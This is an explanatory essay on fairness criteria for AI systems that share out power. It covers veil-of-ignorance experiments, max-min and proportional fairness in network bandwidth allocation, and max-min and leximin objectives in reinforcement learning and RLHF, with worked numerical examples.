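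The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. At the three North American sites, it averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above the $10,000 used as a poverty line in the experiment. In Warsaw, it averaged $19,700. People who agree that an AI system should guarantee everyone enough power may also disagree about how much is enough.

These results count against Rawls's prediction less than they seem to. His argument relied on outcomes that people could hardly accept, and the worst outcome in the laboratory was going home with a few dollars less. Later experiments have also been mixed:

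- Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, found that people preferred more equal distributions behind the veil than in front of it, but only a minority followed maximin.
- Bruner, in *Decisions behind the veil*, found wide support for utilitarianism and for fair equality of opportunity, with utilitarianism taking priority.
- Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) asked people to choose between imaginary societies whose income distributions they knew. Participants preferred a higher lowest income to a higher average.

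A person's choice behind the veil may not match their view of what is fair. In a survey of this research, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report that people choose differently behind a veil than when they act as a planner for others. They also report that many people reject the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, and that most care about whether an inequality comes from effort or from luck.

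#### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what people want from an AI system. They recruited 2,508 participants online for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Participants chose whether an AI assistant, which would also harvest, should help the players who started out most disadvantaged or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players on the dense fields. Participants in the control condition knew their own field when they chose, while those behind the veil of ignorance did not.

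| Study | What was different | Increase in the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Players moved around a virtual field | 2.2 times |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions | No significant effect |

The estimate of 9.3 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger second and third studies are a better guide. In study 5, participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the control group did, but their choices of principle did not differ significantly. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may need a description in words before such reasoning affects their choice.

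In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. Someone who mentions fairness after making a choice may be justifying it rather than explaining it, but the difference between the two percentages is large.

Weidinger and colleagues then assigned participants to a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They were most interested in people who would now lose out by sticking to it. In study 2, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil stuck with that choice, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29% stuck with their choice in the veil condition and 33% in the control condition. Priority for the worst-off was therefore the more stable choice, at least for people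 who had made it without knowing their position.

Weidinger and Gabriel, writing in Nautilus (*Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, 2023), call the work a proof of concept with a fairly small number of people in the United Kingdom and say that such experiments can't replace democratic decisions. Nobody appears to have published a replication with human participants as of December 2026.

The study doesn't show that people prefer maximin to a floor, because it offered no floor. A participant who wanted a guaranteed minimum and then the largest harvest had to choose between a principle that protected the worst-off and one that maximized the total. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could choose the combination, and most of them did. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such hybrid principles for AI. Their study also measured income, in trees harvested, rather than what players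 were able to do, so it doesn't show whether people would want a higher floor for power than for money.

Designers can't settle the question by asking AI systems instead. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. In the main comparison, 29 of 33 AI groups chose the highest average with a floor, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. But the result depended on the model and the language. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose maximin and 15 chose the highest average with a floor, compared with 4 and 21 with American models. When the agents' personas were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement, compared with 4 of 34 in English. An AI system left to pick its own rule for distributing power might choose a different one if its supplier changed or its instructions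 were translated.

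## What has max-min fairness done in communication networks?

Engineers have used leximin, which they call max-min fairness, for decades to share network capacity. They divide the capacity among flows, each a stream of data from one sender to one receiver. An allocation is max-min fair if no flow can go faster without slowing another that is already as slow or slower. *Congestion Control and Traffic Management in ATM Networks* describes this as the most common criterion for a sender's correct share of bandwidth in an earlier generation of networks. *GATE* (Bothra, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still the most common objective in the systems that direct traffic across large networks.

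### Filling the links

Progressive filling finds the max-min fair allocation. It starts every flow at zero and raises them all at the same pace. When a link fills up, it holds the flows that use that link at their current rate and keeps raising the rest.

Suppose flows A, B and C share a link with a capacity of 10 megabits per second (Mb/s), and flows C and D share a second link with a capacity of 4 Mb/s.

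1. Raise all four flows to 2. The second link is now full, so fix C and D at 2.
2. Keep raising A and B. The first link is full when they reach 4, because 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, so fix them too.

The result is (4, 4, 2, 2), a total of 12. The highest possible total is 14, but reaching it requires shutting C off. The max-min total is 14% lower, a far smaller loss than in the worst cases that Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis found. Plain maximin would allow the system to stop after the first step, at (2, 2, 2, 2), because the lowest level is 2 in both allocations.

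An allocation is max-min fair exactly when every flow has a bottleneck, meaning a full link on its route that carries no faster flow. Here the first link is a bottleneck for A and B, and the second is one for C and D, so the allocation is max-min fair. The condition comes from Bertsekas and Gallager's textbook *Data Networks*, and *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness* (Le Boudec, 2021) proves it in both directions. Speeding up a flow that has a bottleneck means slowing another flow on that link that was no faster to begin with. If a flow has no bottleneck, every full link on its route carries a faster flow, so it can speed up by taking a little capacity from those faster flows.

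If a max-min fair allocation exists, it is the only one that leximin ranks highest. Radunović and Le Boudec's *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (2006) takes this result from earlier work and proves that a max-min fair allocation exists whenever the set of possible allocations is closed, bounded and convex. The set is convex if any mixture of two possible allocations is also possible.

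Convexity ensures that the best allocation under leximin, x, is max-min fair. Suppose it were not. Then some other allocation y would give a flow s more without reducing any flow at or below s's level in x. Because the set is convex, it also contains the allocation a small step from x towards y. In that allocation, s gains, the flows at or below its original level lose nothing, and the faster flows stay above that level. Leximin ranks this allocation above x, which contradicts x being the best.

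Sharing each link fairly is not enough to make the whole network fair. In one of Le Boudec's examples, eleven senders share an 11 Mb/s link. One sender's data then continues over a 10 Mb/s link, while the other ten share a 1 Mb/s link. If each link divides its capacity equally and nobody tells the senders to slow down, all eleven get 1 Mb/s on the first link. The ten then lose 90% of their data at the second link, leaving them with 0.1 Mb/s each. The remaining sender gets 1 Mb/s, although it could have had 10 without reducing anyone else's rate. The jobs and housing systems in the earlier example based on Franke's argument have a similar problem, because each is fair only within its own decision.

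### Proportional fairness

Flow C uses capacity on two links. Slowing it by 10%, from 2 to 1.8 Mb/s, allows D to speed up by 10% and A and B by 2.5% each. Proportional fairness, a criterion that the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, favours this change. An allocation is proportionally fair if the percentage changes in the flows' rates would add up to zero or less in a move to any other possible allocation. This is the allocation with the highest sum of logarithms of the rates.

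Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, placed proportional and max-min fairness in a single family. In its usual form, a flow with rate x has the value

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1

and the network maximises the sum of these values. Proportional fairness is the case α = 1, and the allocation approaches max-min fairness as α grows. In the example, the rates are as follows:

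| α | A and B, each | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest total) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 4.22 | 1.55 | 2.45 | 12.45 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 1.88 | 2.12 | 12.12 |
| Limit (max-min fairness) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

At α = 0, A and B can divide their 10 Mb/s in any way. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) also uses the family to train learning agents.

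Heitzig and Potham's score P also belongs to this family. If we count people's attainable goals instead of bits, P gives the same ranking as α-fairness with α = 1 + ξ. Because bits are logarithms, applying proportional fairness to numbers of goals means maximizing the sum of bits. The compromise that engineers reached for bandwidth would therefore give no priority to the person with the fewest bits, and would rank policy C, with (1, 4, 9) bits, above A, B and D.

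Kelly and others preferred proportional fairness for several reasons. Mo and Walrand point out that max-min fairness gives fairness absolute priority over the use of resources. In Le Boudec's example, a long flow crosses four equal links and shares each one with a different short flow. Max-min fairness gives every flow half a link's capacity. Proportional fairness gives the long flow a fifth and each short flow four-fifths, which raises total traffic from 2.5 links' worth to 3.4.

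*Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* describes a weighted version as appealing from the viewpoints of optimisation, game theory and economics. The economic version works like a market in which each link's price rises until demand fits the link's capacity, and each flow spends one unit of money at the total price of its route. In the example with four flows, the first link's price is 0.237 and the second's is 0.408. Flow C uses both links, so it pays 0.645 per Mb/s and gets 1/0.645 = 1.55 Mb/s.

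Each sender has to respond only to the price of its own route. Finding the max-min rates generally requires information about the whole network, but Mo and Walrand designed a method that lets senders get arbitrarily close to those rates using only what they can observe themselves.

The internet's main protocol, TCP, follows neither rule exactly. In its classic form, a sender speeds up steadily until it detects congestion, then halves its rate. Le Boudec explains that this approach became popular because it works with simple first-come, first-served queues. Flows with long delays and many congested links get lower rates than others.

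### One slow device

In 2003, Martin Heusse and colleagues described how devices on an 802.11b wireless network take turns on one radio channel, each with the same chance of sending the next packet of data. If all the devices have plenty to send and use packets of equal size, they get equal rates, which is the max-min fair outcome.

A distant device with a weak signal might send at 1 Mb/s while the others send at 11, so its packets take eleven times as long. Ignoring overheads, two fast devices get 5.5 Mb/s each. If one of them becomes slow, both get 11/12 of a megabit per second, or about 0.92. The total falls from 11 Mb/s to 1.83, and the fast device gets less than the 1 Mb/s that the slow one could reach alone.

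Dividing time equally instead would give the fast device 5.5 Mb/s and the slow one 0.5, which is also the proportionally fair allocation. Compared with max-min fairness, the slow device loses 0.42 Mb/s and the fast one gains 4.58.

In a wired network, giving C another 1 Mb/s takes at most 1 Mb/s from other flows on each link C crosses. On the wireless channel, giving the slow device another 1 Mb/s takes 11 Mb/s from the fast one. The engineering programme for the paralysed resident is a far more extreme case, because nothing limits how much power other people lose for each small gain in the resident's power. Max-min fairness therefore works best where helping the worst-off doesn't take much more from others than helping anyone else would.

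### Splitting flows and misreporting needs

Bob Briscoe, an internet engineer, objected in *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007) that flows are the wrong unit for judging fairness. If Ana sends one flow over a 10 Mb/s link and Ben sends nine, equal rates per flow give Ana 1 Mb/s and Ben 9 Mb/s. File-sharing programs, for example, opened many connections at once. He also objected that comparing rates at a single moment ignores how long people use the network. Someone who transfers files all day can get the same rate as someone who needs the link for a minute.

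Changing α does not help because, as Mo and Walrand note, any rule of this type divides a single link's capacity equally among the flows. Briscoe, building on Kelly's prices, wanted to hold users responsible for the congestion they cause. If rates are proportional to payments, Ben gains nothing by spreading one payment over nine flows. But people with more money can then buy more capacity, which defeats the purpose of a rule meant to put the least powerful first. An AI system that counted accounts or requests instead of people would have the problem Briscoe was trying to solve, since Ben could gain by opening nine accounts. The system would need some way to recognise that all nine belong to him.

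A related difficulty arises in computing clusters, where users need several resources at once. In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a solution called dominant resource fairness. For each user, it finds the resource they take the largest share of, then applies max-min fairness to those shares.

In Ghodsi and colleagues' example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user 2's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. User 1's dominant resource is memory, and user 2's is processors. The rule gives user 1 enough for three tasks and user 2 enough for two. Each user then has two-thirds of the cluster's supply of their dominant resource, and all 9 processors are in use.

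The rule is strategy-proof, so users can't gain by misreporting what their tasks need. If user 1 claims to need 6 gigabytes per task, the rule equalises the dominant shares sooner, and user 1 gets enough processors for only 2.25 tasks. If user 1 claims to need 3 gigabytes, they get enough memory for only 2.7. (These figures allow fractions of tasks.)

This result depends on tasks using resources in fixed proportions and on the system being able to identify its users. With two accounts, user 1 could run about 4.15 tasks instead of 3.

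Dominant resource fairness is strategy-proof, but a system that equalises people's total power would not be, because people could gain by hiding what they own. Dominant resource fairness divides a common pool and ignores what users own elsewhere, so a user with a private computer has no reason to hide it, but also ends up with more than the others.

### Allocating traffic between data centres

The largest current uses of max-min fairness are in the private networks that connect cloud companies' data centres. A central program divides each network's capacity among demands, each of which may combine the traffic of many users. Operators are not aiming to treat people equally, and they can weight the demands, for instance to favour a search service over an advertising service.

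These programs have a harder task than the four-flow problem, because a demand can use several routes. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, sender 1 has a private link and shares a second link with sender 2. Each link has a capacity of 1. Filling all the routes at the same pace gives sender 1 a total of 1.5 and sender 2 a total of 0.5. The max-min allocation is 1 each, because sender 1 can leave the shared link to sender 2. Danna, Hassidim and colleagues, in *Upward Max-min Fairness*, note that the only known way to find the exact solution with multiple routes was to solve a sequence of optimisation problems.

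Allocations must be computed quickly because demand keeps changing. In *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs*, Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) replayed five hours of traffic from the network of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. With a program that took two five-minute periods to compute each allocation, fairness was 20% to 60% lower and total traffic 10% to 30% lower than with one that finished within one period.

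Namyar and colleagues first considered replacing the repeated steps with the weighted sum of sorted levels that approximates leximin. But with many claimants, that sum has the precision problem described earlier.

The practical method divides each demand's rate into bins, such as 0 to 1 Mb/s, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8. Capacity in the first bin has weight 1, the second a smaller weight ε, the third ε², and so on. Eleven bins cover every rate up to about 1,000 Mb/s, however many demands there are, so the weights don't become too small to compute. The method guarantees only that each demand gets between half and twice its exact max-min rate. The weight on extra capacity depends only on the demand's own rate, so the method maximises a priority-weighted sum in which neither of two demands in the same bin has priority over the other.

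Microsoft adopted this method for Azure. Over a month of use, it was on average 2.4 times, and up to 5.4 times, as fast as the previous program, which was also approximate. In tests on production traffic, its fairness stayed within 1% of the previous program's.

Bothra and colleagues use Mo and Walrand's family instead in their program, GATE. It starts at α = 0 and raises α in steps until the allocation stops changing, running many small calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. They tested GATE on data based on a large cloud network. The table's last column shows the average share of its exact max-min rate that each demand received, ignoring anything above that rate.

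| Method | Time to compute | Share of exact max-min rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | About 350 seconds | 100% |
| k-Waterfill, a fast approximation | About 2 seconds | 92% |
| GATE | About 0.9 seconds | 95% |

The exact solver loses its advantage in practice because traffic changes by about 20% before the solver finishes. When Bothra and colleagues adjusted for this, the solver's allocations were 14% short of the ideal, while GATE's score barely fell.

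Other designers put speed first and leave fairness for later. *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that responds to changes within seconds, but it maximises total traffic or minimises the load on the busiest link rather than computing a max-min fair allocation.

### How power differs from bandwidth

These successes depend on features of bandwidth that human power mostly lacks. A router can count the data that passes through it, whereas an AI system has to estimate what people could attain if they tried. Senders can also state how much capacity they want. Network programs treat each request as an extra link with that capacity, so a flow stops growing once it reaches the requested amount. Human power has no such stopping point unless a designer sets a sufficiency threshold.

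Bandwidth is easy to divide, but a device, a job or a decision may have to go to one person. Suppose an AI system can give Ana and Ben either (1, 3) or (3, 1) bits and can't mix the two. Leximin ranks the options equally, and neither is max-min fair, because the person with 1 bit could have more if the person with 3 had less. If the options are (1, 2) and (3, 1), leximin prefers the second, but that isn't max-min fair either. Radunović and Le Boudec use similar examples to show that their general algorithm can fail when no max-min fair allocation exists. If the system can also give each person 1 bit, the algorithm stops at (1, 1), although either person could have more without the other having less.

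The amount of bandwidth also doesn't depend on how it is allocated. A 10 Mb/s link has the same capacity whoever uses it. But people build much of their own power, and as the earlier example with 100 people showed, they build less if the system takes most of it away.

Finally, flows affect each other only by competing for capacity, so one inequality per link is enough to describe every possible allocation. People's powers interact in many other ways. Suppose Ben relies on Ana as his interpreter and always has one bit less than she does, and the system can raise them together from (2, 1) to (5, 4). The best outcome is (5, 4), but progressive filling fails at its first step because it looks for an outcome in which both have the same amount, and none exists. Radunović and Le Boudec trace failures of this kind to the lack of free disposal, the ability to lower one person's level without changing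 anyone else's.

The general algorithm solves this case by maximising the lowest level directly, but it requires a description of which combinations of power are possible. A network operator can get the equivalent information from a list of links and capacities, whereas an AI system would have to predict how people will help, obstruct and depend on one another under every policy it considers.

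## Can a learning system be trained to raise the lowest outcome?

An AI system that serves people can learn by trial and error which outcomes it can bring about, though it can't read the possible outcomes off a list of links and capacities. The standard method is reinforcement learning. At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Over many attempts it improves its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward loses 10% of its remaining value with each step of delay. The return is the discounted total of the rewards.

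A system that serves several people can have a separate reward for each of them. Let Jᵢ(π) be person i's expected return under policy π. Max-min reinforcement learning trains for the policy that maximizes minᵢ Jᵢ(π), the lowest expected return among these people, which is the ex ante form of maximin. In most of this research, the rewards represent things like money, harvests or shorter waits, not power.

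### Why the standard method fails

With one reward r, a system can find the best policy by using the Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ·E[v(s′)]]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. The best action in a state therefore doesn't depend on how the system got there.

The minimum breaks this rule. Suppose Ana received 3 on the first step and Ben received nothing. On the second and last step, the system can give Ana and Ben (2, 2) or (0, 3). Maximin applied to this step alone selects (2, 2). Without discounting, though, the totals would be (5, 2) or (3, 3), so (0, 3) is the better choice because it makes the lowest total 3 instead of 2. If Ana had also received nothing on the first step, (2, 2) would have been better.

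The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose that at each step the system can give either Ana or Ben a reward of 3. With γ = 0.9, always choosing Ana gives returns of (30, 0), and always choosing Ben gives (0, 30). Tossing a coin at each step gives each of them an expected return of 15. Alternating works almost as well, with a return of 15.8 for whoever goes first and 14.2 for the other, but the system has to remember whose turn it is.

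If the system's reward at each step is the lowest payment anyone receives, the Bellman equation works again because there is only one reward, but the system may not maximize the lowest return. If it can also pay both people 1, it will always do that, and each will get a return of 10 instead of 15.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows that both randomness and memory can make policies fairer. One of its methods adds each person's accumulated reward to the state, so the system can make up for earlier inequality.

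### A linear programme for the lowest return

If the system knows all the rewards and transition probabilities, it can find the best policy with a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from this version. The unknowns are z, the lowest return, and d(s, a), the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The programme is to maximise z subject to three conditions:

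- Σ d(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a) ≥ z for every person i
- Σ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·d(s, a) for every state s′
- d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The first condition gives everyone a return of at least z. The second ensures that the system acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Once the programme is solved, the probability of choosing a in s is d(s, a) divided by the sum of d over all actions in s.

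The example with three actions has only one state, so the three frequencies add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Ana's return is 3d₁ + d₃ and Ben's is 3d₂ + d₃. These add up to 30 − d₃, so the lower return can't be more than 15. It reaches 15 only if d₁ = d₂ = 5 and d₃ = 0, which is the coin toss.

The programme is linear because each person's return is a sum of frequencies, each multiplied by a fixed reward. It has one unknown for every combination of state and action, which is far too many for most realistic problems.

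### A game against an adversary

The same problem can be written as a game. An adversary chooses a weight wᵢ for each person, with no negative weights and a total of 1, and the system then maximises the weighted sum of returns. The adversary tries to keep this sum as low as possible. If the system can use random policies, then

min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢJᵢ(π) = max over π of min over i of Jᵢ(π)

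For any fixed weights, the system has a single reward to maximize, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. In the example, the system can get at most 1.5 per step with equal weights, or 15 in total. With any other weights, it could get more by always favoring the person with the higher weight.

An algorithm can find the right weights and still learn the wrong policy. At equal weights, paying Ana and paying Ben are equally good, so a standard algorithm might always pay Ana. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for randomness. With a bonus coefficient of 0.1, the system pays each person 49.8% of the time and takes the third action the other 0.4%. Their algorithm learns the weights and the policy from experience, without a model of the environment.

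Zhang and Shah had already proposed a linear programme and a game for this kind of problem in 2014, with an objective that also gave some weight to overall performance. Later work has reduced the need for a complete model and extended the game to far more claimants. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025), a learner plays repeatedly against a regulator that shifts weight to groups that are doing badly. With Ana and Ben, the learner would favour whoever had more weight, and the regulator would then move weight to the other. The result is fair only on average over many rounds, so the solution is a lottery over policies. For cases where only one run matters, Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising every policy in the lottery for its own shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy can't cancel a shortfall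 under another.

The method can handle very many overlapping groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and 33 could in principle give everyone on Earth a separate one. But a group's return is the total its members receive, and the rewards are never negative, so a subgroup can't have a higher return than the group that contains it. The groups with the lowest returns therefore tend to be very small ones, simply because they have few members. A designer would have to adjust for size, for example by giving each group its own target, which the method allows.

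Games like this can take a long time to settle. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a basic method only guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

### Conflicting preferences in language models

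In 2024, MaxMin-RLHF applied the max-min idea to language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model that predicts these choices, and train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. If 80% of people prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, a single reward model will favour short answers. MaxMin-RLHF instead sorts people into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups.

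The weak point is the comparison between groups. In the usual statistical model, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores would fit the data equally well. Suppose group 1 scores short answers at 1 and long ones at 0, and group 2 does the opposite. Maximin then mixes short and long answers equally. If we add 5 to group 1's scores, group 2 always has the lower score, and maximin produces only long answers, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

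Measuring every group's gain from the same starting model removes the arbitrary constant. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a study of fair prediction, compares groups by relative improvement and uses leximin to break ties. But as with other baselines, the people who gain least may not be the worst off.

### Leximin, one level at a time

Maximin can leave ties for leximin to break. Suppose three actions give Ana, Ben and Cleo outcomes of (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 6). Under maximin, the system must take the first action half the time, which gives Ana and Ben an average of 1 each. It can take either of the other actions the rest of the time, so Cleo's average can be anywhere from 1 to 3.

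Leximin gives Cleo 3. The system can find this solution in stages:

1. Find the highest possible minimum, which is 1.
2. For each person, find the most they could get if everyone else still had at least 1. Ana and Ben can't get more than 1, but Cleo can get 3.
3. Fix the levels of the people who can't get more, and maximise the lowest level among the rest.
4. Repeat until everyone's level is fixed.

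Each round fixes at least one person. If each person could get more than 1 under some policy that left everyone else with at least 1, an equal mixture of those policies would give everyone more than 1, so 1 would not have been the highest minimum. With 100 people, the procedure takes at most 100 rounds and 5,050 step 2 checks. It resembles progressive filling, but each check requires solving a separate optimisation problem.

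Small errors matter because each stage relies on the ones before it. If the system sets the first minimum slightly too high, the next problem has no solution. If it sets the minimum slightly too low, later stages can use the difference to benefit people who are better off. Rounding can also make someone look stuck when they could still gain a little.

*Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure that maximises the lowest expected level, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest, and so on, without lowering any earlier sum. In the example these sums are 1, 2 and 5. The procedure never has to identify whose level cannot be raised further.

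The main result is that the whole procedure can be carried out with a solver that takes a weight for each person and returns the option with the highest weighted sum of their levels. The procedure calls this solver repeatedly with different weights to build a lottery whose expected levels are best under leximin, assuming that nobody's level is ever negative. The lottery needs only a manageable number of options, even if there are astronomically many to choose from.

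This helps because sums are often much easier to maximise than minimums. Suppose a system has to hand out items that can't be split, and each person's values for the items add up. To maximise the sum, it can give each item to whoever values it most. Finding the allocation with the highest minimum is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the system may use a lottery, it can find the leximin solution efficiently by maximising sums.

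A solver that guarantees 90% of the best weighted sum produces a lottery within 90% of the leximin optimum, but this guarantee can allow large losses for people who are not the worst off. If the best outcome is (1, 100), Hartman and colleagues multiply both levels by 0.9 and require a result at least as good as (0.9, 90) under leximin. The outcome (0.91, 0.91) passes because its lowest level is higher, even though the second person loses 99% of what they could have had.

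The options could also be complete policies, with a reinforcement learning algorithm as the solver. But algorithms that rely on neural networks usually have no guarantee of reaching any fixed share of the best result, such as 90%.

### Smoother objectives

Siddique and colleagues consider the bare minimum an inefficient objective and use the generalised Gini welfare function instead, a sum of the sorted levels in which lower levels have larger weights:

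G = w₁u₍₁₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > … > wₙ > 0

The weighted sum that approximates leximin has this form. Siddique and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises G is also best for some fixed weights on individual people. A single neural network can therefore learn a range of fair policies, and users can choose among them later. In three simulated domains, their methods found fairer solutions than standard methods did.

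In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2023) explains the link to maximin with a version of Rawls's thought experiment. One player designs a world, and an opponent then decides which of its inhabitants the designer will become. The designer should maximise the lowest level if the opponent can choose freely, but restricting the opponent's choice leads to a milder rule. For example, in a world of two people, the opponent might have to give the designer a 60% chance of becoming one person and a 40% chance of becoming the other, choosing only who gets the 60%. The opponent would pick the worse-off person, so a world with levels (1, 5) is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 to the designer, which is also its Gini value.

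An α-fair objective changes the weights gradually as people's returns change. Xu and colleagues weight each agent's improvement by the inverse of that agent's return raised to the power α, apart from a small constant. At α = 2, an agent with a return of 10 gets a hundredth of the weight of an agent with a return of 1. They prove that the exact form of the method never lowers the shared objective and approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the objective by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium can still be poor if improving the objective would require two agents to change their policies at the same time.

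### Recent experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their method in two simulated worlds, CleanUp and CommonHarvest. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In CommonHarvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Agents trained on the α-fair objective achieved fairer outcomes and a higher total than agents trained on the plain sum with the same kind of algorithm. A fairer objective can't raise the highest possible total, so the agents trained on the sum must have learned a policy that fell well short of it.

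Traffic control shows a similar pattern. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) penalised unequal queues and cut worst-case starvation (vehicles being held up) by up to 86%. The full system also shortened average waits by 11% to 40% compared with an earlier learning method. It included a safety penalty and planned routes, so the queue penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

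Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, trained three agents to resuscitate a patient in a simulated hospital. They measured how evenly the agents shared the work with Jain's index, which is 1 if all three do the same amount and 1/3 if one agent does everything. Some baselines had a fixed penalty for inequality. The new method set a target for the index and raised the penalty whenever the agents missed it. These are averages over five runs:

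| Training method | Task success | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 87% | 0.43 |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Target of 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 |
| Target of 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Target of 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Target of 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 |

Dividing work more equally didn't reduce task success below the level with no penalty. The claim that the method enforces its targets is less convincing. Ekpo and colleagues report that the agents satisfied the constraint at least 99% of the time, but the average index is below the target both when the target is 0.65 and when it is 0.75, so the two figures must measure different things. Jain's index also doesn't measure how much the worst-off agent has, since levels of (1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9) both score 1.

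In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) trained a mediator to raise the lowest return by choosing who leads at each step. In one of their examples, two people want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Whoever decides gets 2 and the other gets 1. If the same person always decides, the lower average is 1, but if they take turns, both average 1.5. The mediator tracks past rewards, so it can let an agent that acted fairly lead again. In several simulated environments, this led to fairer returns than the baselines. Such a mediator could suit human power because it leaves all other decisions to the participants. However, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi assume that followers respond to each leader in a simple way that everybody can predict.

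If all participants are interchangeable, raising the lowest expected return need not reduce the average. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) prove this in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* for systems in which one platform coordinates many identical participants, such as taxi drivers. If the policy treats them all alike, they have the same expected return, so the lowest equals the average. The platform can therefore maximise the average and assign the good and bad jobs at random. In simulations of machine replacement and New York taxis, Tu and colleagues report better trade-offs between fairness and efficiency than with other methods. The theorem would not apply to the paralysed resident in the city example, who isn't interchangeable with the neighbours.

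### Why power is harder to optimise than reward

In the max-min linear programme, the rewards are fixed in advance, so the 3 that Ana receives for one action doesn't depend on what the system does next. But a person's power does, because Heitzig and Potham calculate the person's chance of reaching each goal from a prediction of how everyone, including the AI system, will behave.

Suppose Ben is in a hallway with a locked door on each side, and an AI system has the keys. His three possible goals are to be in the hallway, in the left room or in the right room, and he has already met the first. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, his power depends on the system's policy:

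| Policy | Ben's power |
|---|---|
| Always open the left door | log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit |
| Always open the right door | log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit |
| Toss a coin when Ben wants to leave | log₂ (1 + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.58 bits |
| Open the door Ben asks for | log₂ (1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.58 bits |

The coin toss is an equal mixture of the first two policies, so it would also give Ben 1 bit if power worked like reward. The last two policies might open each door equally often, yet Ben's power differs by 1 bit between them. His power is therefore not a sum of fixed rewards weighted by frequency, and the simple linear programme no longer applies. Random choices helped Ana and Ben share payments, but here they leave Ben unable to count on reaching either room.

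A lottery can still work if the system draws a complete policy once and we measure power after the draw. Ben then has 1 bit whichever door the system picked. Hartman and colleagues' reduction could be applied this way by treating each policy as one option. The difficult step would then be the solver's, which is to maximise a weighted sum of people's power. Heitzig and Potham connect this problem to performative reinforcement learning, in which a policy changes the rewards the system is trying to maximise.

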